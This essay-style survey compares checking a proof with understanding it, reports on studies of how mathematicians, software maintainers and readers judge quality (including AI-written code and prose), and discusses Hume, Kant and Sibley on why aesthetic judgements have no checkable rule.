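The computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that people write bad proofs too. In his first term as a graduate student, in 1985, his adviser gave him an early handwritten manuscript of the switching lemma, an important result about the limits of simple circuits. He spent many hours decoding it until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and Fortnow had none. He only really understood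 the lemma years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

Fortnow had checked the proof by hand, roughly as a proof checker's kernel would, and he was sure it was correct but couldn't say why it worked. So the difference between checking a proof and understanding it is older than AI, and a person who checks a proof doesn't necessarily understand it.

Bad writing may be easier to fix than the reactions in October suggested. Fortnow asked Claude to rewrite OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. The resulting paper was more readable, and he thinks Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model. This suggests that AI can do some of the explaining as well as produce the proofs, though referees still need to check the rewritten versions.

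### Taking a checker's word for it

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". In his view, he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who believes nothing until compelled. He thinks Lean mechanises the sceptic's role. But people also learn by being sceptical. In an example he borrows from the mathematician David Bessis, anyone who tries to imagine a straight line meeting a circle in three places fails, and comes away convinced that two is the maximum. Mathematicians build their intuition by challenging their own mental pictures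 like this for years, and they don't get that practice from reading that a program accepted a proof.

"Appeal to authority" fairly describes what most people do when they hear that Lean has accepted a proof. But this authority is unusually open, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, as dozens of people did for the Riemann hypothesis. Ordinary mathematics often requires more trust. Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several celebrated theorems in his own field and relies on their authors and on colleagues who he hopes have read them. Friedman's point about lost practice is more persuasive, and no improvement in the checker would restore that practice.

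### Explanations without a kernel

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, wants to give explanation a status closer to that of proof. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes academic credit for what he calls motivated explanations, which mainly answer the question "how would you think of that?" A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has met the problem it solves, whereas a proof can start with a definition that has no apparent motivation. It may begin with a natural but wrong idea and then repair it, which no proof may do. It should also explain why the theorem was worth asking about.

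Sanderson accepts that the quality of such an explanation isn't a yes-or-no matter, and writes that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations." He chose "motivated" over words like "lucid" because he finds it easier to check. A reader can ask whether it is clear where each new idea came from.

The two proofs at the start of this section show the limits of that test. The proof by induction fails the test because the formula n(n + 1)/2 appears without explanation. The other proof derives the formula, but it relies on the trick of writing the sum backwards. One reader may find that obvious to try, while another may wonder how anyone would think of it. The test is precise enough to help an author improve a draft, but two readers may still disagree about whether a proof passes.

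People can also value a proof for reasons that have little to do with its conclusion. For more than 30 years, Calegari has drawn inspiration from Roger Apéry's proof that ζ(3), the sum 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + …, is irrational. He cares less that ζ(3) is irrational than that the proof seems to him to hint at a deeper connection nobody has yet explained. Another correct proof of the same theorem might contain no such hints.

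### Whether mathematicians agree about proofs

Philosophers have tried to define what makes a proof explanatory, mostly by offering examples and trusting readers to react as they did. In 1978 Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof must depend on a property that distinguishes the object in the theorem from related objects. He gave a proof of the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n as an example of one that doesn't explain. Michael Resnik and David Kushner answered in 1987 with a proof that met Steiner's criterion but explained nothing, and another that seemed to explain its theorem but failed the criterion. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, object that both sides relied on their own intuitions without checking whether mathematicians share them.

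They had already studied the words mathematicians use. For *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014), 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, each thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed. They rated how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it, on a five-point scale. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Apart from one group of insults such as "careless" and "crude", which hardly anyone thought fitted their proof, the adjectives fell into four groups:

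- aesthetics, with words such as "striking", "ingenious" and "beautiful";
- intricacy, with "dense" and "difficult", and "simple" as an opposite;
- utility, with "practical" and "informative";
- precision, with "careful" and "rigorous".

These dimensions were close to independent, so a proof's precision is a poor predictor of its beauty. The correlation between "beautiful" and "rigorous" was only 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" was 0.08, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although many mathematicians have said that beauty in a proof is mostly simplicity. A program can count the steps in a proof, but on this evidence, training a system to find simple proofs would not also lead it to find beautiful ones.

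"Enlightening" correlated much more strongly with "beautiful", at 0.57. This gives some support to the idea in *Motivated proofs* (2020) that beauty and understanding are connected. That paper uses the philosopher Carlo Cellucci's definition, which says a proof is beautiful if it lets readers see how each part contributes to the whole. But "explanatory" had a correlation of only 0.20 with "beautiful", so mathematicians don't seem to use those two words interchangeably.

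Because everyone rated a different proof, the first study couldn't show whether mathematicians agree. In the second, 112 mathematicians rated the same one. They read a proof of the Sylvester-Gallai theorem: if finitely many points in a plane don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof is short:

1. Consider every line through at least two of the points, together with every point that is not on that line. Choose the line L and the point P that are closest to each other.
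2. Suppose that L contains three or more of the points. Let Q be the place on L nearest to P. Two of the points on L must then lie on the same side of Q, though one of them may be at Q itself.
3. Draw a line from P through the farther of those two points. The nearer one is closer to this new line than P is to L.
4. This contradicts the choice of the closest pair, so L contains exactly two points.

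The researchers took it from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of proofs that its editors consider close to perfect, and the editors call this one "simply the best". Most of the participants disagreed. On an aesthetic scale from 4 to 20, 60.4% rated the proof below the midpoint of 12 and 31.5% above it. Opinions on the other three scales were widely spread too. The ratings fell into three groups:

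| Number of mathematicians | Aesthetics | Precision | Utility | Intricacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | High | High | High | Low |
| 25 | Low | Low | High | Low |
| 36 | Very low | Low | Low | Low |

Neither participants' career stage nor their field, pure or applied mathematics, predicted their ratings. Careless answers probably don't explain the spread, because individuals rated the different adjectives on each scale consistently. The choice of adjectives may explain some of it. The aesthetic scale used "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking", and a mathematician could find a short, neat proof beautiful without calling it profound. The study also covered only one proof. Even so, trained people disagreed about a few lines that experts had picked out for their beauty, and they could do so without disputing the proof's validity.

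Other experiments suggest that people share some responses to proofs. Johnson and Steinerberger (2017), in *The Universal Aesthetics of Mathematics*, asked people with varying mathematical experience to match arguments with paintings and pieces of music, and found signs of a common pattern. But two people can agree that a proof feels more like Bach than Schubert and still disagree about whether the proof is good.

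Agreement can also come from hearing what others think. In a further experiment, reported in *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein found that mathematicians' aesthetic judgements of proofs tend to conform to other people's. A famous proof's reputation may therefore rest on fewer independent opinions than it appears to. The participants in the Sylvester-Gallai study saw the proof without the editors' praise, which may be one reason they were less impressed.

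### Code that passes its tests

Software engineers have long had to deal with work that runs correctly but is hard to understand. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) describes his doctoral research in the 1980s, in which he analysed what programmers said aloud while maintaining software. He hopes that some of what he learned about understanding programs will carry over to proofs. Comprehensibility has more immediate practical value in code, though, because somebody will probably need to change the program later, whereas a theorem stays true even if nobody understands its proof.

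SWE-bench, a widely used test of AI coding, measures only whether the code works. The model is given a real problem reported to an open-source project and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch succeeds if it passes the project's tests. In practice, a maintainer of the project would also have to agree to merge the patch into the shared code.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' judgments in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. METR estimated that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the agents scored about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

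Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each AI system's approval rate by 68%. A system with a 34% approval rate, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50%. The estimate of roughly half includes this correction.

The reviewers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor quality. In the first two cases, the tests accepted an incorrect patch, and better tests could catch the error. Poor quality is often a matter of judgement. Suppose a program crashes whenever a list is empty. One patch corrects the function that mishandles empty lists, while another adds a special case in each of the six places that call it. Both stop the crash and pass the tests, but the second leaves the next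 programmer with six special cases to keep track of.

An earlier, much smaller METR study, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of that code was ready to merge as it stood. Common problems included missing tests and documentation, poor formatting and code that was hard to maintain.

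The agents in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates probably understate what current models can do. The agents also couldn't revise their work in response to a maintainer's comments, as human contributors normally can. Some of the faults are also easy to check for automatically. A program can reject bad formatting or functions without documentation, but a maintainer still has to read the documentation to judge whether it helps.

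## Why aesthetic quality has no rule to check against

A maintainer who finds some documentation unhelpful can usually say why, but can't point to a rule that proves it. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether any rule could prove that something is beautiful. Arguments by David Hume, Immanuel Kant and Frank Sibley still shape the debate.

### Hume's key

People's tastes differ, even among friends with the same education. Hume argues in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that they differ more than they seem to. Everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, because the words imply praise, but critics who agree on the words often disagree about which books deserve them. In science, he thinks, people usually disagree less than they seem to, and many disputes end once they explain their terms.

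Hume points out that nobody consistently believes all tastes are equally good. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. Hume still takes the view seriously. The argument for it is that a feeling of pleasure isn't a claim about anything outside itself, so it can't be mistaken.

So some judges must be better than others, and Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste the wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other of iron. People laugh at them both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

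The key settles the matter even for people who could taste nothing odd. Hume's equivalent for a poem is a general rule of art, drawn from works that people have long admired. A good critic can show a doubter examples in which the doubter feels the effect of the rule, then show that the same rule applies to a passage that did not move the doubter. The doubter must then admit to having missed something.

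The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the key proves that there was iron and leather in the cask, but not that the wine was good or that a trace of iron made it worse. Evidence about a poem can be limited in the same way. Suppose a critic says that one line of an old poem sounds wrong, and a manuscript then turns up showing that somebody else added it. The discovery confirms that the critic heard a real difference, but a reader may still prefer the poem with the line.

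Hume's rules also can't override readers' responses, because he regards the rules as generalisations about what has pleased readers. The Italian poet Ariosto mixes serious and comic styles and keeps interrupting his own stories. Hume thinks readers enjoy him despite this, but says that if they turned out to enjoy the supposed faults, these "cannot be faults", and the rule against them would be wrong. In a proof checker, by contrast, a step that breaks the rules is invalid even if every mathematician likes it.

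### The verdict of true judges

Hume's final standard of taste is therefore the joint verdict of true judges, people with good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. Their verdict may take a long time to emerge, because fashion and envy distort early opinions. Homer, who pleased readers in Athens and Rome, still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later.

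Hume asks how anyone could tell these judges from pretenders. His standard would be circular if good works were the ones good critics admire and we could identify good critics only by their admiration for good works. He replies that whether someone is a good critic is a question "of fact, not of sentiment". People may disagree about whether a critic is prejudiced, but they can argue about it with evidence.

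We can check some of the five qualities without knowing whether the book is good. For example, anyone can find out whether a critic has read widely or is a friend of the author. A blind test could even measure delicacy, for instance by changing one word in each of twenty poems to see if the critic notices. But Hume says that the best test of delicacy is to appeal to models that many nations and ages have approved, so his test relies on works already judged good. He could answer that these models owe their status to centuries of readers and not to the critics under test. However, he also says that people of delicate taste lead everyone else's opinions, so the readers' judgment isn't independent of the judgment of such critics.

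Passing all these tests would show that a critic notices more than other people, but not that they should like what the critic likes, since a taster can detect iron in wine and still enjoy it.

One of Hume's examples shows how hard it is to apply the test of time. He thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby with Milton. Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* became one of the most widely read books in English, and few critics today would find the comparison with Addison absurd. Hume's theory allows for such corrections but doesn't specify how long to wait for them.

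Hume also accepts that some differences in taste cannot be settled. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks no standard can decide between them, so even a perfect panel of judges would leave such questions open.

### Kant on proof

Kant argues in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) that a judgement of taste includes the expectation that everyone will agree, even though no proof can make anyone agree. Someone who calls a flower beautiful expects this agreement, as if beauty were a property of the flower, but doesn't expect everyone to enjoy its smell, which may give another person a headache.

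Other people's opinions can't prove that something is beautiful. If one person sees a wood in the distance and everyone else sees a town, their agreement is good evidence that it's a town. But if a hundred people praise a poem that someone finds dull, that person may start to doubt their own taste, or pretend to like the poem, but the praise doesn't make it beautiful to them.

Rules can't prove that a work is beautiful either. Kant says he would stop his ears if a playwright cited famous critics to show that a play obeyed every rule, and would sooner suppose that the rules were wrong. He compares this to being told that a dish contains only ingredients he likes, but he would still have to taste it. Someone can say that all tulips are beautiful and infer that the next one will be, but for Kant the claim about all tulips generalises from earlier judgements of taste and isn't one itself.

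Taste can still improve. Kant describes a young poet who is sure his poem is beautiful, whatever his friends and the public think. Years later, when practice has sharpened his judgement, he changes his mind of his own accord.

If nobody can prove that a thing is beautiful, it is hard to see why everyone ought to agree that it is. Kant answers that pleasure in beauty comes from the imagination and the understanding working in harmony, and that everyone needs both faculties to make any judgement. *Kant's Deduction of Judgments of Taste* sets out a well-known dilemma for this argument. If the faculties alone are enough to produce the pleasure, then everything people can experience should please them, which is absurd. If the pleasure requires something more, people may differ in that respect, and universal agreement doesn't follow. The paper holds that one version of Kant's argument escapes the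 dilemma in a strict sense, by relying on a premise he uses nowhere else.

Kant's claim about proof is easier to defend. Someone who doubts that everybody ought to find the flower beautiful can still accept that no argument will make a person enjoy it. But many judgements of quality aren't reports of enjoyment. A reader can admit that a novel is tightly constructed without liking it, and such descriptions are less obviously beyond proof.

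### Sibley on "delicate" and "garish"

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, deals with descriptions of this kind. He is interested in what people notice and leaves aside what they like. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a painting has pale colours and kneeling figures, but it takes some taste to see that it is delicate or lacks balance. The second kind of quality depends on the first, since a vase is delicate because of its colours and curves. Sibley nevertheless argues that no list of ordinary features can guarantee an aesthetic quality. He contrasts aesthetic terms with several other kinds:

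- A figure is square if it has four equal sides and four right angles.
- "Intelligent" has no fixed definition, but being good at chess can only count in favour of it, and enough evidence of this sort puts the matter beyond doubt.
- An offer and an acceptance make a valid contract unless something such as fraud or duress defeats it.
- Pale colours and slender lines typically go with delicacy, but a vase that has them all may turn out to be insipid.

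The same feature can strengthen one work and weaken another. A regular metre gives one poem its power and makes another monotonous. Ordinary features such as colour can rule out an aesthetic description. For example, a painting that consists only of pale blue and grey bars on a fawn background can't be garish. A checker built on such rules could therefore reject some wrong descriptions but could not confirm that any description is right.

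Sibley argues that each aesthetic quality depends on a work's whole combination of features, so a slight change may determine whether the work has that quality. The shade that makes one picture delicate would spoil another. This would still be true if people could name every shade and curve exactly, so he denies that the problem is a shortage of words.

A checker can handle work that is sensitive to small changes if its rules determine the effect of each change. Swapping two terms can ruin a Lean proof, for example, but the kernel can detect this. Sibley claims that no comparable rules exist for "delicate".

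### A checklist for two sentences

Suppose a writer is working on a story about a woman whose husband has just died. The writer has two versions of a sentence about her first breakfast alone:

- A: She set two cups on the table, then put one back.
- B: She put one cup back, having set two on the table.

An editor scores them with a checklist:

| Item | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | Yes | Yes |
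| Twelve words or fewer | Yes (11) | Yes (11) |
| No word longer than two syllables | Yes | Yes |
| No word for an emotion | Yes | Yes |
| Includes both actions | Yes | Yes |

Both sentences score five out of five, but one reader much prefers A. In A, the woman puts out two cups from habit and remembers only after the comma, so the reader makes the mistake with her. B puts the correction before the mistake, and "having set" sounds like a witness statement.

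The editor could add a sixth item, that events should come in the order in which they happened. A would then win by six to five. But the new item gives the wrong result for another pair:

- He locked the door of the house he had sold that morning.
- He sold the house that morning, then locked its door.

The second sentence is in chronological order, and many readers would find it flat. The first puts the sale at the end, where it changes the meaning of locking the door. Chronological order therefore weakens the sentence about the house, even though it improves the one about the cups.

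A better item might be "put last whatever changes how the reader sees the rest". This favours the preferred version in both pairs, but only a reader can judge which part has that effect, so applying the editor's rule would take taste. It resembles Hume's words of praise, which everyone accepts in general but people disagree about in particular cases.

The reader's reasons for preferring A are still useful, because they point to details that someone else may have missed, and that person may reread the sentences and agree. Sibley says critics persuade people in much this way, by drawing attention to details, making comparisons and imagining changes, such as a lighter yellow in one part of a painting. But another reader could accept every observation about the two sentences and still prefer B, because A seems too neat and B's flatness suits a woman numb with grief, and neither reader would have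 misread the sentences.

### Objections to Sibley

The philosopher Eddy Zemach objected that people draw aesthetic conclusions from ordinary descriptions every day. Someone who hears the plot of a film can often tell that it is dramatic. A complete description should support such conclusions even better. A musical score contains no verdict on whether the music is beautiful, but a good musician can tell by reading it. One could also describe a painting as a list of points and their colours, complete enough to make an exact copy.

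Kulka (2009), in *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, accepts that a complete description is enough to determine a work's aesthetic quality, but denies that it amounts to a rule. A statement about everything identical to the *Mona Lisa* applies to only one painting, so it doesn't help anyone judge another. A nearly complete description doesn't determine quality, because an artist could make the *Mona Lisa* cross-eyed and twist her mouth while leaving more than 99% of the points unchanged.

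This reply proves less than Kulka thinks. It shows only that the share of unchanged points is a poor measure of how similar two paintings look to people. A measure that gave more weight to the eyes and mouth would do better, but only experiments could show how well it would predict people's responses to new paintings.

Zemach also compared a snob who has no taste with a colour-blind physicist. The physicist can't see red but can identify red objects by measuring the light they reflect, and Zemach thought the snob could learn similar signs of delicacy. Kulka answers that this assumes what Zemach needs to prove, namely that delicate objects share some physical property as red ones do. Sibley had imagined a similar person, who works out rules by shrewd observation. He did not deny that this person might often be right, but he thought the person was only guessing and that a slight change in an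 object could make the guess wrong.

Kulka argues that Sibley's thesis covers too much. A description of pointed arches, ribbed vaults and flying buttresses is enough to show that a cathedral is Gothic. A description can also establish some faults. We can know that a two-hour play that keeps repeating its first three minutes is boring without seeing it. Kulka therefore limits the thesis to praise. No partial description can guarantee that a work is beautiful or well balanced, because every style has both good and bad examples.

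He adds that if these qualities had rules, someone could write a manual for producing masterpieces, and no such manual exists. The lack of a manual is evidence that nobody has found the rules, but they might still exist.

Fabian Dorsch suggests that critics reason from a work's ordinary features, but too quickly to notice, much as a chess master sees that a move is bad. Nguyen (2023), in *Art as a Shelter from Science*, replies that a chess novice can reach the master's conclusion by working through the same reasoning slowly. A novice in art can't reach a critic's verdict this way. Chess also has an agreed way to win, so the players can find out whether the master was right.

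Kulka is partly playing devil's advocate, since he believes people can justify aesthetic judgements by comparing a work with altered versions of itself. Comparing the two sentences about the cups clearly shows what the order of events contributes, but the two readers still disagree about which version is better.

### Taking someone's word for beauty

People often accept a theorem because someone who understands the proof tells them it is true. It is less clear that they can justifiably accept that a painting is beautiful on someone's word. The philosopher Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle is that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that, except within very narrow limits, one person can't pass them on to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) calls people who reject reliance on aesthetic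 testimony pessimists and their opponents optimists. They disagree about bare testimony, such as a friend calling a painting beautiful without giving reasons.

Pessimists point out that it would be odd to say "*Guernica* is harrowing" without having seen Picasso's painting, but not odd for someone who has never been to Portugal to say that Lisbon is its capital. Optimists reply that people happily accept that a lost work was beautiful. People also spend time and money on films that friends recommend, which would be strange if the recommendations told them nothing. Optimists also cite the beauty of mathematical proofs, but this example is risky because the mathematicians in Inglis and Aberdein's study disagreed widely about the beauty of a single short proof.

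Pessimists disagree about what is wrong with aesthetic testimony. Some say it can't provide knowledge. Others, such as Robert Hopkins, accept that it can, but think a further norm forbids people to rely on it. Aaron Meskin, who counts as an optimist, thinks people are cautious because those who praise art are often snobbish or poorly informed, which makes their word less reliable than testimony on most other subjects.

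A listener also has a hard time finding out which critics are reliable. If a critic recommends ten films and the listener loves them all, this shows that they share a taste, but both might have bad taste. By contrast, the listener can check a weather forecaster's record against the actual weather.

*My Delicate Taste* concludes that none of the arguments for pessimism defeats a plausible version of optimism, though optimists still have to explain why pessimism is so appealing. Sauchelli's *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (2023) defends the principle against supposed counterexamples such as conceptual art.

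Nguyen tries to explain the appeal of the rule against relying on experts to judge beauty, without treating beauty as unknowable. A marathon runner could reach the finish sooner by taxi but would miss the point of the race. Similarly, someone could learn from experts which paintings are beautiful but would miss the experience of looking and judging. On this account, art historians and school boards rely on experts so freely because they mainly want correct answers. Nguyen suspects that the rule is modern and belongs to a particular Western tradition.

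Nguyen uses the term "ur-beauty" for beauty that people may discover by any method, and "appreciative beauty" for what they can grasp only by judging for themselves. He tentatively suggests that ur-beauty is a tendency to produce certain feelings in suitable viewers. If so, people could study it as they study anything else, and he thinks they might be justified in using machine learning to predict which action films will be awesome.

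Even if Nguyen is right, looking at a painting doesn't settle doubts about a friend's praise of it the way checking a proof settles doubts about a theorem. Everyone who checks the proof correctly will get the same answer, but two careful viewers may disagree about the painting.

### Missing measurements and missing standards

Some of these obstacles come from a lack of evidence. Without settling what beauty is, researchers can find out how often experienced readers agree, whether a critic notices a changed word, and which features of a sentence predict that people will like it. On Nguyen's tentative account of ur-beauty, these studies would even measure beauty, and a good enough prediction could be right about a poem nobody had read yet.

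But that account refers to suitable viewers, and measurement alone can't determine who they are. Suppose that 80% of general readers preferred sentence A and 70% of published novelists preferred B. A larger survey would make both figures more precise, but it wouldn't show which group to follow. Hume's five qualities are a proposal about whose opinions should count, which people can support with good reasons but can't confirm with a survey. And if two qualified readers disagree only because one is twenty and the other fifty, there may be no fact about which of them is right.

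Kant's objection is also one of principle, but it is narrower. Even a perfect prediction that someone will love a poem is not that person's experience of the poem. So nobody can enjoy art on another person's behalf, but the objection doesn't rule out having someone else predict what that person will enjoy.

Sibley gives good reasons to doubt that any rule could guarantee that an object is graceful, but a rule might still be right 95% of the time, and only trials could show whether such a rule exists. Even then, it would not have the authority of a sound proof checker. If good readers went on finding a sentence clumsy after the rule had accepted it as graceful, they would have found a mistake in the rule, whereas a proof that a sound checker accepts is valid even if every reader dislikes it.

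## How far human judges agree about quality

Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how strongly, different judges give the same verdict on the same work. Without an answer key, it is often the only thing researchers can measure, but a high or low figure is easy to misread. If two editors choose the same story from a pair, they may have recognised the better one, they may share a taste, or they may have matched by chance, as two people tossing coins do half the time.

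### Mistakes and differences of taste

In the simplest model, every reader prefers story A to story B, but readers get tired or distracted, and each reports the preference correctly 70% of the time. Two readers agree if both are right (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), which comes to 58%. Agreement can therefore be low even when the judges know a good deal. The AI safety researchers who compared research proposals for *TASTE* agreed on about 53% of pairs before discussion. In this model, judges who are each right 62% of the time would agree at that rate.

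The same arithmetic limits how well anyone can predict a single verdict. A program that always chose A would always identify the shared preference but match a single reader's report only 70% of the time.

Adding judges helps, provided their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right about 78% of the time with three judges, 84% with five and 92% with eleven.

If nobody makes mistakes, but 70% of readers prefer A and 30% prefer B, two readers picked at random agree 58% of the time, and a majority of five chooses A about 84% of the time. These figures are the same as before, but the majority is now outvoting people who reported their preference accurately, rather than correcting mistakes. A panel of a thousand would choose A almost every time, and 30% of readers would still prefer B. If most of that 30% were poets, a panel of poets might choose B just as reliably.

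Researchers can tell the two cases apart by asking the same readers again once they have forgotten their first answers. The distracted readers would repeat their verdict only 58% of the time, while the readers with settled tastes would always repeat it. The same people siding with one another over many pairs of stories is also a sign of different tastes. Real panels probably contain some of both kinds of reader, and a single agreement figure doesn't show the proportions.

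### Amabile's panels of experts

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile defined a product as creative insofar as "appropriate observers independently agree" that it is (quoted in Jeffries, Zamenopoulos and Green, 2017). She meant observers who know the field. In her Consensual Assessment Technique, experts score a set of works without conferring, comparing the works with one another instead of applying a rubric. They don't have to defend their scores, and Jeffries notes in *Amabile’s Consensual Assessment Technique* (2012) that they may not even know why one work seems more creative than another.

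Experts often agree closely under these conditions. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) report that reliability is usually above 0.70 and often in the 0.90s, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Jeffries and colleagues reached 0.92 for graphic design, where earlier studies had found less agreement.

These figures sound stronger than they are, because they describe the panel's average score and not how well two judges agree. If r is the average correlation between two judges' scores and n is the number of judges, the reliability is roughly

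α = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

so a large panel can have a high α even if its members barely agree.

Kaufman and colleagues gave 205 students ten minutes each to write a science-fiction poem in the style of a haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity. The student panel had a reliability of 0.935 and the poets' panel 0.832, but the students' figure was higher only because there were more of them. A panel of ten students would have had a reliability of 0.575. These reliabilities imply an average correlation of about 0.33 between two poets' scores and about 0.12 between two students' scores.

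Averaging across 106 students cancelled out most of their individual quirks, so if they had simply been noisier judges than the poets, their average should have been close to the poets' average. But the correlation between the two averages was only 0.216, or about 0.24 after correcting for the noise left in both. The students' average was stable, but it mostly measured something other than what the poets were responding to.

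Other comparisons have given different results. Kaufman and colleagues cite evidence that gifted high-school writers agreed well with one another and that their ratings correlated significantly with those of experts. In one of Amabile's early studies, artists' ratings of children's collages correlated at 0.65 with art teachers' ratings and at 0.44 with psychologists'. Some researchers found too little agreement among their experts to make a comparison, and the mathematicians who rated the Sylvester-Gallai proof split into three groups. In *A scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries question the consensual assessment technique's reputation as a gold standard, partly because procedural choices affect its reliability.

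Experts may also agree because they had similar training rather than because they recognize quality. The ten poets had answered a notice on a website for alumni of a poetry workshop, so some may have learned the same tastes from the same teachers. Amabile's definition doesn't distinguish between these two causes of agreement. Kaufman and colleagues treat the experts' combined verdict as the best available in its time, but accept that later generations may revise it.

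### Experts and lay readers on AI prose

The best evidence on AI writing comes from a contest in which experts and lay readers judged the same passages. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Alice Munro and Kazuo Ishiguro. For each task, a writer received twenty excerpts from an author's books, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of another passage by that author. The writer then turned the summary into 200 to 450 words in that style, with no time limit, for $75. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions.

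For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on chosen examples). They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of a few hundred words, and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. They then trained the model to produce each passage from its summary. The examples did not include the passage it would later have to imitate.

The 28 writers and 131 lay readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Nobody judged their own work. Three experts and five lay readers saw each pair, and the majority decided.

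*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a preregistered version of the study, with hypotheses and methods published in advance and 516 lay readers. The expert panel appears to be the same one, with identical agreement figures, so the expert results are a second analysis rather than a second experiment. The table gives the share of comparisons in which judges thought the AI passage was better written.

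| Judges | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, by majority of three | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Lay readers, by majority of five | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Experts, counting every verdict | About 27% | 58% |
| 516 lay readers, counting every verdict | About 57% | 70% |

The approximate percentages are calculated from odds ratios, which look more dramatic. For example, lay readers chose fine-tuned AI over the human about 70% of the time, but the odds ratio is 5.42. The ratio divides the odds of choosing AI (70 to 30) by the odds of choosing the human (30 to 70), so it is roughly the square of 70/30.

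Counting by majority also makes a preference look stronger than it is among individual judges. When the models had only instructions, a majority of experts preferred the human writer in 82.7% of pairs, but individual experts did so about 73% of the time.

When the model was given only instructions, lay judges preferred the AI passage in 84 of 150 pairs (56%). A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in six, so the result is less clear than the first paper's abstract suggests when it describes lay judges as consistently preferring AI. Among 516 readers, the preference for AI on writing quality was small but clear. The same readers had no significant preference about which passage was closer to the original author's style until the researchers fine-tuned the model.

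Experts agreed with one another far more than lay readers did. The papers measure this with kappa, which is 0 if judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. On writing quality, the experts' kappa was 0.41 for the first set of pairs and 0.67 for the fine-tuned set, while the larger lay panel's was 0.08 and 0.12. A kappa of 0.67 means two experts chose the same passage in roughly 84% of the fine-tuned pairs. The experts agreed more on these pairs even though they no longer usually preferred the human writer's passage, so they weren't simply responding to signs of who had written it.

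### What fine-tuning changed

The fine-tuning result is strong evidence against the idea that the clichés, purple passages and needless explanations critics often find in AI prose are built into the technology. The experts had mostly rejected passages from three models, including GPT-4o, but extra training of GPT-4o reversed their verdict. The median cost was $81 per author, including the cost of generating text. Pangram, an automatic detector, flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages as machine-made but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

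Plain copying doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers checked that the model had not reproduced phrases from the books, and its passages overlapped little with the originals. So AI can write a page that trained readers, judging blind, like at least as much as one by a talented young novelist.

The margin among experts was modest. The 95% confidence interval for a single expert's chance of choosing the fine-tuned passage runs from about 52% to 63%. The 90 pairs also contained only 30 different AI passages, each compared with three human ones. But the result didn't depend on just a few authors, since readers as a whole preferred the model's writing for 28 of the 30.

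The comparison was also limited, because the experts judged the AI's passages against human imitations of Ishiguro and the others, not against the authors' own writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues left the originals out because judges might have recognised them. Writers imitating someone else may not be writing at their best, while the fine-tuned model had trained for exactly this task on everything the imitated author had published.

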